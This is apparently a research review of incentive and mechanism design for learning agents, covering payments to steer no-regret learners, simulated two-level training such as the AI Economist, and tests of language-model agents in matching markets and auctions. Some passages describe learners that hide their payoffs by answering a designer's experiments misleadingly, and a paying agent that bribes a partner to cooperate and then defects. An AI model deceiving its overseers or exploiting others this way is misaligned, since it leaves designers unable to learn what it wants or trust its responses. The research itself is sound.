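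Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a stag hunt and on two-player Kuhn poker, with agents that used CFR+. In the stag hunt, the agents began to follow the recommendations after the first few updates, when the recommendations were still close to random. Agents from ten different starting points first moved towards choosing stag half the time, then towards always choosing stag as the recommendations improved. In poker, the payments and both gaps were unsettled at first, then fell over the first 50,000 steering rounds. These figures leave out the rounds used to learn the agents' utilities.

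### What if agents don't learn separately?

The revived search depends on the agent starting fresh in each new context. Suppose the agent instead ignores contexts and picks the action that would have earned more over all rounds so far. The first two pairs of tests happen to give correct answers and narrow the range for the gap to between 0.17 and 0.39. But the high payments in those tests put B ahead of A by about 333. The designer next offers 0.22 for 5,184 rounds. An agent that learned separately in each context would choose B in at most 18% of those rounds, but this one chooses B in 83% because A needs almost 4,300 rounds to catch up. The designer therefore concludes that the gap is at most 0.24, which permanently rules out the true value.

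An agent can satisfy the assumption while reusing what it knows about the game across contexts, as long as its regret is low in each context considered alone. But there is little reason to expect low regret in each context from an agent whose developer never planned for such labels. All the contexts involve the same underlying game, and an ordinary learning algorithm would treat them as more of the same data. A designer could check by running the same test after a period of high payments and again after a period of low ones. If the agent behaves differently in the two tests, earlier payments are still affecting its behaviour.

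Zhang and colleagues' method for a single agent avoids the problem because it uses no signals. Their method for several agents does need signals. Without them, an agent might build up so much negative regret while the designer studies the others that its behaviour would reveal nothing when the designer later studied it. Zhang and colleagues leave open what a designer can learn about several agents through payments alone. Yorulmaz and Başar list weaker assumptions about contexts as future work.

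### When the designer can act but not pay

Some designers can influence an agent only through their own moves, like the platform that chose how many listings to inspect. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) show that such a designer can't, in general, earn its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner whose payoffs it doesn't know. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever strategy the designer uses, some no-regret learner makes it fall short of its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. This is true even if the designer knows it is in one of these games. It could steer the learner successfully if it knew which one, so the loss comes from having to learn the learner's payoffs.

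A learner can satisfy the no-regret condition and still hide its payoffs from the designer. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the designer experiments in 1,000 of a million rounds, the learner can give misleading responses to every experiment and add at most 0.001 to its average regret. If the designer instead experiments in a fixed share of all rounds, the experiments may lower the designer's average payoff per round by a constant amount.

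Payments help because they let the designer reward any action directly, whereas the designer's moves in the game change the learner's incentives only in ways the game allows. But some of the contrast between the positive results and the impossibility result may come from their different assumptions about regret. The positive results assume a known limit on the agents' regret, proportional to √T, while the impossibility result allows any learner whose average regret per round goes to zero.

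The designer can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates its behaviour, for example that the learner always moves towards a better response to the designer's last action. If the platform inspects 25% of listings and the seller shifts towards standard goods, the seller's switching point must be above 25%. A shift towards premium goods when the platform inspects 75% means the switching point is below 75%. Each observation halves the range, so seven are enough to locate the switching point to within one percentage point. Past rounds don't affect the result, because the designer only needs the direction of a single move. The proof covers games in which each side has two actions. The approach extends to designers with more actions, but it is not known whether it works for learners with more than two.

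The designer can also succeed if the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, and the designer knows its exact form and step sizes. Under multiplicative weights, each round multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by e^(η × payoff difference), where η is the step size. If η is 0.1 and the odds rise by 5%, the payoff difference is about 0.49. The designer tries each of its own actions many times to average out noise. This recovers the learner's payoffs, up to changes that don't affect the learner's best responses. The designer needs to see the learner's probabilities as well as its actions. A wrong step size would distort the result, as a wrong learning speed did for DIML.

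Once the designer has an estimate, it should stay on the safe side of that estimate. If the platform knows only that the seller's switching point is between 48% and 52%, it can inspect 53% and earn 3.47 instead of nearly 3.5. If the learner's total regret grows as √T, the designer's average loss from learning and caution can fall as T^(−1/4).

### Adaptive incentive design

Control theorists who work on this problem usually study agents that choose an amount and respond to each new incentive immediately. Much of their work builds on Ratliff and Fiez's *Adaptive Incentive Design* (2021), in which the designer estimates the agents' preferences from their responses and sets incentives as if the estimate were true. Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence*.

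The main difficulty is that a designer that settles on incentives that work stops learning what the agents want. Suppose a consumer's marginal cost of using x units is θ₀ + θ₁x, where a negative cost is a benefit. Under a tax of p per unit, the consumer picks the x for which θ₀ + θ₁x + p = 0. If a tax of 1 leads it to use 1 unit, (θ₀, θ₁) could be (−3, 2) or (−2, 1). To reduce consumption to 0.5, the designer needs a tax of 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, but it can't learn which case is right by repeating the tax of 1. Earlier work therefore assumed *persistent excitation*, meaning that the incentives keep varying enough to be informative. But varying the incentives also keeps pushing the agents away from the target.

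Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, resolve this conflict by making experiments rarer over time. The designer tracks how much information it has accumulated and experiments, by issuing a random incentive, only when this falls below a slowly rising threshold. Otherwise, it uses its current estimate. The number of experiments up to round t grows as t^γ log t, for any γ the designer chooses from 2/3 up to 1. With γ at 2/3 and ignoring constant factors, about 14% of the first million rounds are experiments. This share falls toward zero over time, and the designer's average loss falls with it. In 100 simulated runs with three agents, both the estimation error and the average loss fell at the predicted rates. When the experiments were small, though, the average loss barely moved over the period simulated.

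That version requires each agent's costs to depend only on its own action. The later framework by Vasileiou and colleagues allows agents to affect one another. It also lowers the minimum γ to 1/2, so only about 1.4% of the first million rounds need to be experiments. The framework can handle agents whose costs fluctuate, too. These fluctuations affect both the responses and the errors in the designer's equation, which biases an ordinary estimate. The designer can remove the bias by issuing the same incentive three times, using one response to check that the agents aren't at the limits of what they can do and combining the other two so that their independent errors cancel out on average.

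Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, extend the approach to agents whose actions change a shared environment, such as countries that pollute the same air. The designer announces payments for a whole season, observes a noisy record of what happened, and revises its estimate of the agents' preferences before the next season. It also adds a random element to each season's payments and shrinks it over time. The average social loss and the average difference between taxes collected and subsidies paid both fall to zero. The method handles uncertainty only about preferences, so the designer must already know how actions affect the environment.

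All three methods assume that agents respond to every new incentive by playing their best response or the resulting equilibrium. The agent that took 150 rounds to switch would mislead a designer using these methods, who would attribute the effects of old incentives to the current one. An agent that distorted its responses on purpose would also mislead the designer. For slow learners, Vasileiou and colleagues point to work by Maheshwari and colleagues in which the designer changes its incentives more slowly than the agents learn, so that the agents can settle between changes.

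### Keeping reports truthful while the designer learns

A designer can also ask agents for information, provided that the payments make honesty their best response. The payments needed may depend on what the agents believe, which the designer doesn't know at first. *Multi-Agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a mechanism that starts with payments large enough to keep honesty best under a wide range of possible beliefs. As reports accumulate, the range narrows and the designer can pay less. Reports remain truthful with high probability, and the designer's total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. No adaptive mechanism that keeps reports truthful can achieve a slower rate of growth.

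The approaches place their demands in different places:

| Approach | What the designer controls | How agents must behave | What the designer must know or see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by paying, one agent | Payments | Low regret overall | The agent's actions and a limit on its regret |
| Learning by paying, several agents | Payments and signals | Low regret under each signal | All agents' actions and a limit on their regret |
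| Learn, compute, steer | Payments, contexts and recommendations | Low regret in each context | The rules of the game, the path of play and a limit on regret |
| Acting without paying | Its own actions | Updates of a particular kind | Its own payoffs, the learner's probabilities and how it updates |
| Adaptive incentive design | Payments that depend on amounts chosen | Immediate best response or equilibrium, with stable preferences | The general form of the agents' costs |
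| Adaptive mechanism design | Payments for reports | Honesty whenever it pays best | The agents' reports, from which it learns their beliefs |

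## Can the rules be learned by simulating the agents?

The methods in the last section learn from agents doing real work, so every experiment requires payments, takes time or causes bad outcomes. A designer can instead build simulated agents and let them learn under a candidate rule. This takes two levels of learning. At the inner level, the agents adjust their behaviour to earn more under the current rule. At the outer level, another learner scores the outcome by some measure of welfare and adjusts the rule. The cycle repeats until the score stops improving.

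### The outer gradient

Write φ for the settings of the rule, θ for the settings that determine the agents' behaviour, and W for the designer's score. A small change in the rule then affects the score as follows:

dW/dφ = ∂W/∂φ + (∂W/∂θ × dθ/dφ).

The term ∂W/∂φ is the rule's direct effect on the score if behaviour stays the same. The term in brackets is the rule's effect on the score through changes in what the agents do.

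Suppose an agent that works l hours earns l coins, pays a share t of them in tax, and finds the work as unpleasant as losing l²/2 coins. Its best choice is to work 1 − t hours, so the tax raises t(1 − t) coins. At a rate of 0.6, the agent works 0.4 hours. Per unit increase in the rate, revenue changes by +0.4 directly and by −0.6 because the agent works less. The total is −0.2, so a designer who wants revenue should lower the rate towards 0.5, where revenue is highest. A designer who looked only at the direct effect would keep raising the rate until it reached 1, when the agent would stop working and the tax would raise nothing.

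With payments, the error is in the opposite direction. A payment's direct effect is its cost, so a designer who ignored how the agents respond would cut every payment to zero.

A formula gives the agent's response in the tax example, but simulated agents usually learn through thousands of small updates, each of which depends on the one before. Calculating the exact effect of the rule means tracing it through the whole sequence, which takes a great deal of computation. A common shortcut is to look only at the next update. If an agent moves its settings by a step β in the direction that raises its utility U, then

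new θ = θ + β × ∂U/∂θ,

and the rule's effect on behaviour is β × ∂²U/∂φ∂θ. This is how much the rule changes the direction in which the agent is learning.

The process is also unstable. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the agents and the designer each face a problem that shifts whenever the other learns. The rule changes when the agents have barely adapted to it, and the designer judges each rule by agents that are still adapting. A good tax can look bad because the agents haven't yet learned to earn a living under it.

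### Paying learners to cooperate

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) used the next-update shortcut to train a planner that rewards and punishes two learning agents. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The planner tries to maximise the total of these rewards, which excludes its own payments, so it can learn only from how those payments change the agents' behaviour.

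If a planner pays a bonus b for cooperating, the advantage of cooperating changes from −1 to b − 1, because defecting otherwise earns 1 more whatever the other agent does. An agent that cooperates with probability p then makes an update proportional to p(1 − p)(b − 1). Cooperation by either agent adds 2 to the total reward, so the planner's gradient is positive and the bonus rises. While the bonus is below 1, the agents still drift towards defection, but each increase in the bonus slows the drift. The planner's gradient is proportional to p²(1 − p)², so it is about 360 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at the experiment's starting point of p = 0.25. A planner introduced after the agents have settled into defection therefore has almost no gradient to learn from.

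Baumann and colleagues tested the full method on this game, on a stag hunt, and on Chicken, in which defecting is the better choice only if the other agent cooperates. The table shows the probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | No planner | With planner | After the planner is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
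| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the stag hunt, cooperation continues after the planner stops intervening because it is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner learned to reward cooperation and then, once cooperation was common, switched to punishing defection, which by then required less intervention because few agents defected.

Each of these agents had one adjustable number, and the planner could calculate their expected rewards exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3% and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later covered the same experiments at greater length.

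### Agents that pay each other

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) lets agents reward one another instead of using a central planner. In its Escape Room game, an agent gains 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Ordinary learners never cooperate to open it. Adding "give a reward" to their list of actions helps only sometimes, because in reinforcement learning an action's value depends on what follows in the same episode, but a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, after further updates.

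Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate function for choosing payments. The recipients updated their behaviour using the payments they received, and all the agents played another episode. Each payer then adjusted its payments based on its reward in that episode minus what it had paid. The total reward came close to the maximum, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three.

They also tried Cleanup, a game in which agents pick apples that grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. One agent became a cleaner, while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Late in training, the payer also began to reward cleaning shots that missed the waste. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cleaner had stopped missing, so the payer no longer saw the misses that would have kept its payments accurate.

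Payments between agents don't always serve the group. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in a prisoner's dilemma, the payer bribed its partner to cooperate and then defected. The pair's total reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues left open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others.

Later work influences agents in other ways. Song (2026), in *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems*, describes agents that learn how to judge each other's reputations and, based on those judgments, whom to cooperate with. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train guidance for just one member of a cooperative team, so that the others adapt to it and the team reaches a preferred equilibrium.

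### The AI Economist

The best-known two-level system, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), sets taxes in a simulated economy of four or ten agents that gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Each house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the agents share the revenue equally. The planner can see incomes and trades but not skills.

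Zheng and colleagues trained their planner by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the welfare that resulted when it tried different tax rates, without calculating how taxes change the agents' updates. This captures how the agents adapt to taxes only if they have had time to respond, so the order of training matters. They first introduced the cost of labour gradually, then exposed the agents to largely random taxes so that they would learn to work under many different schedules. The planner began to optimise only after about 30 million steps. When it started too early, it failed to improve.

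They first checked the method on a simple economy in which each agent makes a single decision and the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula gives the best taxes. The learned taxes closely matched the formula. In the full economy, where the best taxes are unknown, the learned taxes beat Saez's with four agents by 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on another. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than without taxes.

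Saez's formula did worse partly because it treats each agent's response separately. One of its inputs is how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. A standard regression on the simulated data estimated this at about 0.87, but the formula raised welfare most when Zheng and colleagues set it to about 3. One reason for the gap is that the agents trade. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so prices fell and the poorest agents earned less, even though the tax didn't apply to them.

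The agents also learned to lower their taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others. The learned taxes lost some revenue to this but still produced the highest welfare.

### Democratic AI

The simulated taxpayers learned from scratch to maximise a formula. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained simulated players to imitate people, used them to develop a rule, and tested that rule on real people.

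In Koster and colleagues' game, four players each receive coins in every round and choose how many to put into a common fund. One player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. Koster and colleagues used data from earlier games to train neural networks to predict what a person would contribute next. They then trained an outer learner to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players, whose votes depended on their payouts relative to the coins they had received. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to play again.

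The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against returns in proportion to the coins contributed, and 54.5% against a rule that rewards people for the fraction of their coins they contribute. It is similar to this last rule, but gives almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. In the games with the most unequal starting amounts, it won 47.4% of votes against its closest rival, which was not reliably different from an even split.

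Koster and colleagues then trained a second rule on simulated players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations. When players started with unequal amounts, the second rule paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all players started with the same amount, people had no clear preference. The choice of simulated agents therefore mattered most when real players' interests differed.

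*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of both teams, describes later work. Researchers adapted the tax simulation to balance Covid-19 deaths against unemployment. Others simulated online platforms, wage-setting and whole economies.

### Inferring hidden traits while learning the rule

A rule trained on one set of simulated agents may suit others poorly, because agents differ in ways the designer can't see. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, try to solve this by learning the simulation itself from the agents' behaviour. They assume each agent has a fixed hidden trait, such as a skill or a preference, that governs how it responds to the rules.

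Their method trains four components together:

1. A *posterior tracker* reads the complete record of an episode and infers each agent's trait.
2. A *world model* takes the current situation, the rule and the inferred traits, and predicts what happens next and how much welfare results.
3. A *prior tracker* guesses the traits during an episode from what has happened so far. It learns by trying to match the posterior tracker, which has the advantage of hindsight.
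4. The designer's *policy* chooses rules using these guesses. It practises both on real episodes and on imaginary ones that the world model generates.

Nobody tells the trackers the true traits. The posterior tracker and the world model learn together by minimising

(predicted next state − actual next state)² + c × (how far the inferred traits depart from a uniform guess).

The squared error rewards traits that help to predict behaviour, while the other term, weighted by c, discourages overconfident guesses.

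One test shows why changing the rules helps. Four agents of unknown types collect resources on a small grid. Each type can produce one resource, and can profit from storing another only if a teammate produces it. The designer regroups the agents every ten steps. An agent that stores nothing may lack the right teammate, so its behaviour after regrouping can reveal its type. The method achieved the highest group reward of the algorithms Zhang and colleagues compared, and needed the fewest training steps to reach a set target. It also led on both measures in a test where the designer placed five facilities for eight agents with different preferences.

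The third test used the AI Economist's simulation with four agents that kept learning. The method achieved about the same productivity as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more equality. Another method that also learned a model of the environment, without inferring traits, raised equality but greatly reduced productivity.

These results suggest that a designer can run fewer real experiments by inferring the agents' traits. But an inferred trait is just something that helped the model predict behaviour under the rules already tried, and it need not correspond to a real skill or taste. Two explanations may fit the record equally well but give different predictions under a new rule, as with utilities inferred from a single equilibrium. Imaginary episodes can't settle which is right, because they come from the same model. Zhang and colleagues list interpreting the traits and scaling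 up to very large systems as unsolved problems. They also argue that Democratic AI, and a 2025 sequel on allocating resources so that people keep exchanging them, would be hard to scale.

### A language model as the designer

The outer learner can also be a language model that rewrites the design as text and code. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) gave this job to a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. At the inner level, another language model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote programs to play Cleanup with ten agents and Gathering, a simpler apple-sharing game, with four.

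The coding agent could change the other model's instructions, the feedback that model received after each attempt, the ready-made functions it could use, and the number of attempts it made, but not the games or the scoring. In each cycle, the coding agent edited some of these, ran the inner level and measured welfare on new random versions of the game. It kept the edit if the score rose and undid it otherwise. This method requires no gradient, but it wastes many edits. Over 12 runs, the coding agent kept 47 edits and discarded 46.

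Gallego compared two welfare measures in Cleanup. *Efficiency* is the total reward of all agents per step, and *maximin* is the reward of the worst-off agent over the whole game. The table gives averages over two runs for each setting.

| Model writing the programs | Design | Efficiency | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original, by hand | 1.93 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Optimised for efficiency | 3.20 | −211 |
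| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Optimised for maximin | 3.16 | 290 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Original, by hand | 0.86 | −151 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Optimised for efficiency | 3.12 | −196 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Optimised for maximin | 2.57 | 179 |

Under the efficiency measure, the coding agent typically had some agents clean all the time while others ate. It added an explicit fairness rule in all four maximin runs and in none of the four efficiency runs, although its instructions differed only in the measure. In three of the maximin runs the agents took turns to clean, and in the fourth they all switched together between cleaning and picking apples. With Gemini, fairness reduced efficiency by almost nothing, because taking turns kept the river clean enough for apples to grow. With Sonnet, it reduced efficiency by about a sixth.

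This is weaker evidence about incentives than it looks, because one program controls all ten agents and none of them can refuse its turn to clean in order to earn more. Gallego acknowledges that the results are solutions to a coordination problem, not equilibria among self-interested agents. A designer in a market with many owners would still have to give each agent enough incentive to clean. Gallego leaves programs that differ between agents to future work.

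A closer test would run each simulated agent on its own language model, as in the marketplace of Bansal and colleagues, and have an outer learner adjust the fees or search results. The simulated agents could then be the same models that real buyers use. Behavioural tests would be needed to check whether these models respond predictably to incentives.

### What does a simulated result prove?

A good result in simulation shows that a rule works for the simulated agents, with the actions available to them. Simulation can also reveal effects that theory overlooks, such as a tax on the rich lowering the incomes of poor agents who traded with them. Matching Saez's formula in the simple economy was a useful check of the method, but it is little evidence that the larger simulation resembles any real economy. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to real policy, and Tacchetti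 and colleagues point out more generally that such results can be only as valid as the model behind them.

Some of the gap arises because simulated agents can't do everything real ones can. The simulated taxpayers could shift income between years by choosing when to work, but they had no way to hide it. A tax that looked robust in the simulation might fail once evasion was possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the ranking of tax schedules depends on agents having no responses beyond those in the simulation. Similarly, a marketplace's charge for each large order may work on simulated buyers but lead real buyers to split their orders.

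Simulated agents may also learn differently from real ones. Baumann and colleagues built their planner on the assumption that the agents would take a small step towards higher reward. A real agent might run another algorithm, ignore small payments, or not learn between transactions. Koster and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that such differences matter. When they changed only the simulated players, the resulting rule was one that people liked less.

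A designer can look for such problems by fixing the rule and testing it on agents that played no part in its training. Studies vary a lot in what they count as a new population. Gallego used new random versions of each game but the same program for the agents, so the tests show whether a program works on a new map, but not whether the design works for new agents. Koster and colleagues checked their imitations against 384 people whose data they had not used for training, then tested the rule on thousands of new players. For AI agents, a comparable test would include models from other developers and learning algorithms that the designer never simulated, though a small trial with real agents would be better still.

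The learned taxes may work less well for new populations, because they depend on the economy in which they were trained. When Zheng and colleagues repeated training in the same setting, they got similar schedules, with a typical distance of 0.15 between them. The typical distance was 0.57 between schedules from settings that differed in the map, the number of agents, where the skilled agents started or the welfare measure.

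Even a perfect simulation can't provide the guarantees of classical mechanism design. If simulated agents still report honestly after a billion steps, they may have failed to find a profitable lie. If the outer learner finds no good rule, there may be none to find. For example, Song and colleagues proved that in markets where participants swap goods and invite their contacts to join, no rule can combine honest reporting with the usual standards of stability and efficiency. Song now proposes to discover new matching rules by training a designer and strategic players against each other. Those rules would still need a proof or a separate test.

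### Who chooses the welfare measure?

The outer learner will maximise whatever score it receives, so choosing the score is often the most important design decision. Suppose three candidate rules lead to the following incomes for three agents. The fifth column multiplies total income by Zheng and colleagues' measure of equality, which is 1 when all incomes are equal and 0 when one agent has all the income.

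| Rule | Incomes | Total income | Lowest income | Equality × total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 45 | **60** | 5 | 20 |
| B | 8, 20, 22 | 50 | 8 | **36** |
| C | 10, 11, 12 | 33 | **10** | 31 |

Each measure picks a different rule. Multiplying equality by total income is equivalent to adding up the agents' incomes with specific weights, so it is not the neutral compromise it may seem. The weights fall evenly from 2 for the poorest agent to 0 for the richest, however many agents there are. With three agents, the score is twice the lowest income plus the middle one, so raising the richest agent's income from 22 to 100 under rule B would leave the score at 36.

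The choice of measure changed the ranking in the tax experiments too. Zheng and colleagues' other measure averages the agents' utilities, giving more weight to those with low incomes. Saez's taxes always beat a simplified US federal schedule on that measure, but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

An absurd outcome can also score well on a single metric. For comparison, Gallego ran a method that optimises only the instructions to the language model. In one maximin run with Sonnet, every agent cleaned the river and none picked apples. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but efficiency was −2.87.

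Koster and colleagues trained their rule to win votes so that researchers would not have to choose the measure. But somebody still has to decide who votes, on which alternatives, and how to predict the votes during training. Koster and colleagues also acknowledge that majority voting can benefit the majority at the expense of minorities, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the score. In a market of AI agents, the obvious voters are the agents' owners. One vote per agent would reward owners for running more agents, while one vote per owner would give a company with a thousand agents the same say as someone with a single shopping assistant.

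## Do language-model agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

Every method described so far assumes that an agent values some outcomes more than others and acts accordingly. This is nearly true by design for a reinforcement learner, because its developer gives it a reward to maximise. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, and nobody gives it a utility function for shopping or bidding. Researchers therefore have to test whether it behaves as if it had one, and whether its behaviour changes when the incentives do.

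### Are a language model's choices consistent?

Economists test for preferences by looking for contradictions in an agent's choices. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A can't be maximising any fixed utility, and a trader could keep charging it a little for each swap. In an early test of this kind in 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues compared GPT models with textbook axioms of rational choice and reported the emergence of economic rationality, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026). *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used models' choices between pairs of outcomes to fit a utility score to each outcome, and reports that these choices form a more coherent value system as models become more capable.

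Fitting one score to each outcome treats every contradiction as random noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. If a noisy agent with a single ranking picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Each model compared every pair among 50 items, in four wordings and both orders, with random labels. In nearly all cases, the models violated this rule by more than any single ranking with independent noise could explain. The violations persisted even within a single wording and order. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

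Chawla and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Explaining DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas took the equivalent of almost five rankings. Gemma 4 31B's answers to those dilemmas took only one, but its judgements of jokes took about three. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models hold more than one set of values. However, OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of US city populations also took almost five rankings, and those questions have right answers. Patchy knowledge is a likelier explanation there, and it may account for some of the other results too. All seven models are small by current standards.

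A designer's predictions can be badly wrong if an agent's preferences vary between choices, for whatever reason, and the designer doesn't know it. Suppose an agent chooses A over B half the time. A designer who assumes the logit rule with a sensitivity of 1 infers that the agent is indifferent, and expects a payment of 1 for choosing A to raise A's share to 73%. But if the agent values A at 4 more than B on half of its choices, and B at 4 more than A on the rest, the payment raises A's share to only 52%.

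Choices between financial assets look more orderly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models menus of assets with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked the assets consistently and rejected those that were clearly worse. All were risk averse, though to different degrees. But moving an asset to another position in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third asset could change how strongly it preferred one of the other two. The models' preferences were therefore fairly stable in order but not in strength, which is a problem for a designer who has to match the size of a payment to that strength.

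Buchanan and Foster also point out that a language model uses the logit rule to pick each token, the unit of text it produces. The model computes a score for each token, and the sensitivity is 1 divided by the *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness. If option A scores 1 more than option B, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. An owner can therefore change how an agent responds to a payment by changing the temperature, without changing the model. The experiment forced models to answer with a single token, so it measured something like snap judgement. An agent that reasons first may choose differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that results in this literature generally depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

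### Matching markets: do models report honestly?

Experimenters can assign a model's preferences instead of trying to infer them, then test whether the model finds the best strategy in a mechanism where that strategy is known. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) does this with markets that match five applicants to five places without using prices. Each applicant had a true ranking of the places but could submit a different one to the mechanism. The models were GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with its reasoning mode off, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

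| Mechanism | How it works | Is honesty always a best response? | Honest rankings from models | Honest rankings from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Places hold their best applicant so far, and rejected applicants try their next choice | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | The same, but rerun without applications that displaced others for no gain | No | 87% | About 70% |
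| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants are taken in random order, and each gets the remaining place it ranked highest | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade their priorities at different places | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | Places fill permanently, starting with applicants who rank them first | No | Lowest of the five | Many misreport |

The human figures come from earlier experiments. The comparison is most direct in the first two rows, where Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and two of the markets from a study of people. In these rows, models were more honest than people under both mechanisms. Between the two mechanisms, models were more honest under the one that guarantees that honesty is the best strategy, whereas people were more honest under the other.

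Top trading cycles is the exception. Honesty is always a best response under it, yet Gemini was less honest than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the top trading cycles procedure may be too complex for the model to follow. Models also reported honestly less often when the same market was described as a job market than when it was described as high school or nursery admissions.

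The agents may have been honest so often partly because their training text described the mechanism. Some named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. Such familiarity is useful to a designer who adopts a well-known mechanism, but it gives less reason to expect similar honesty under a new one that no textbook describes.

Hoshino and colleagues also let agents negotiate matches freely in natural language. When the researchers paired agents at random for each conversation, at most 60% of the results in any setting were stable, meaning that no applicant and place would both prefer each other to their current matches. With deferred acceptance, the lowest rate was 86%.

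### Auctions: simpler rules help

The second-price auction has the same best strategy as an *ascending auction*, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. A bidder in the sealed-bid version has to work out why bidding its true value is safe whatever the others do, which is easier to see in the ascending version. A bidder that values the item at 30 can't lose by staying in at a price of 20, because it can still leave before the price passes 30, whereas leaving at 20 guarantees that it gets nothing. Economists call a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever an agent could depart from the best strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

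In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) compared the two formats using three bidders with values from 0 to 49 dollars. The table gives the average difference between a bid and the bidder's true value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

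In the sealed-bid auction, the models' most common plan was to bid just below the true value to keep a profit. This makes sense in a first-price auction but is pointless here, because the winner doesn't pay its own bid. People usually bid too much instead. Even so, the same auction formats may help both. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that mechanisms rank in the same order for models and people.

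A designer who can't change the format can explain it better. Zhu and colleagues added a short statement that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what the bidder pays. The average absolute error fell from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars. Describing what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to 1.29 dollars. In deferred acceptance, a statement that a rejection only sends the applicant to its next choice cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to 0.2%. The auction improvements narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance after correcting for all twenty prompts tested, so their exact size is uncertain.

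More reasoning did not always help. Asking bidders to think about what their opponents would do raised the average error by 0.76 dollars. Asking them to consider the worst case changed what they wrote but not, on average, how they bid. The safety statement worked, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Designers should therefore judge whether an explanation worked by the agents' bids, not by their accounts of them.

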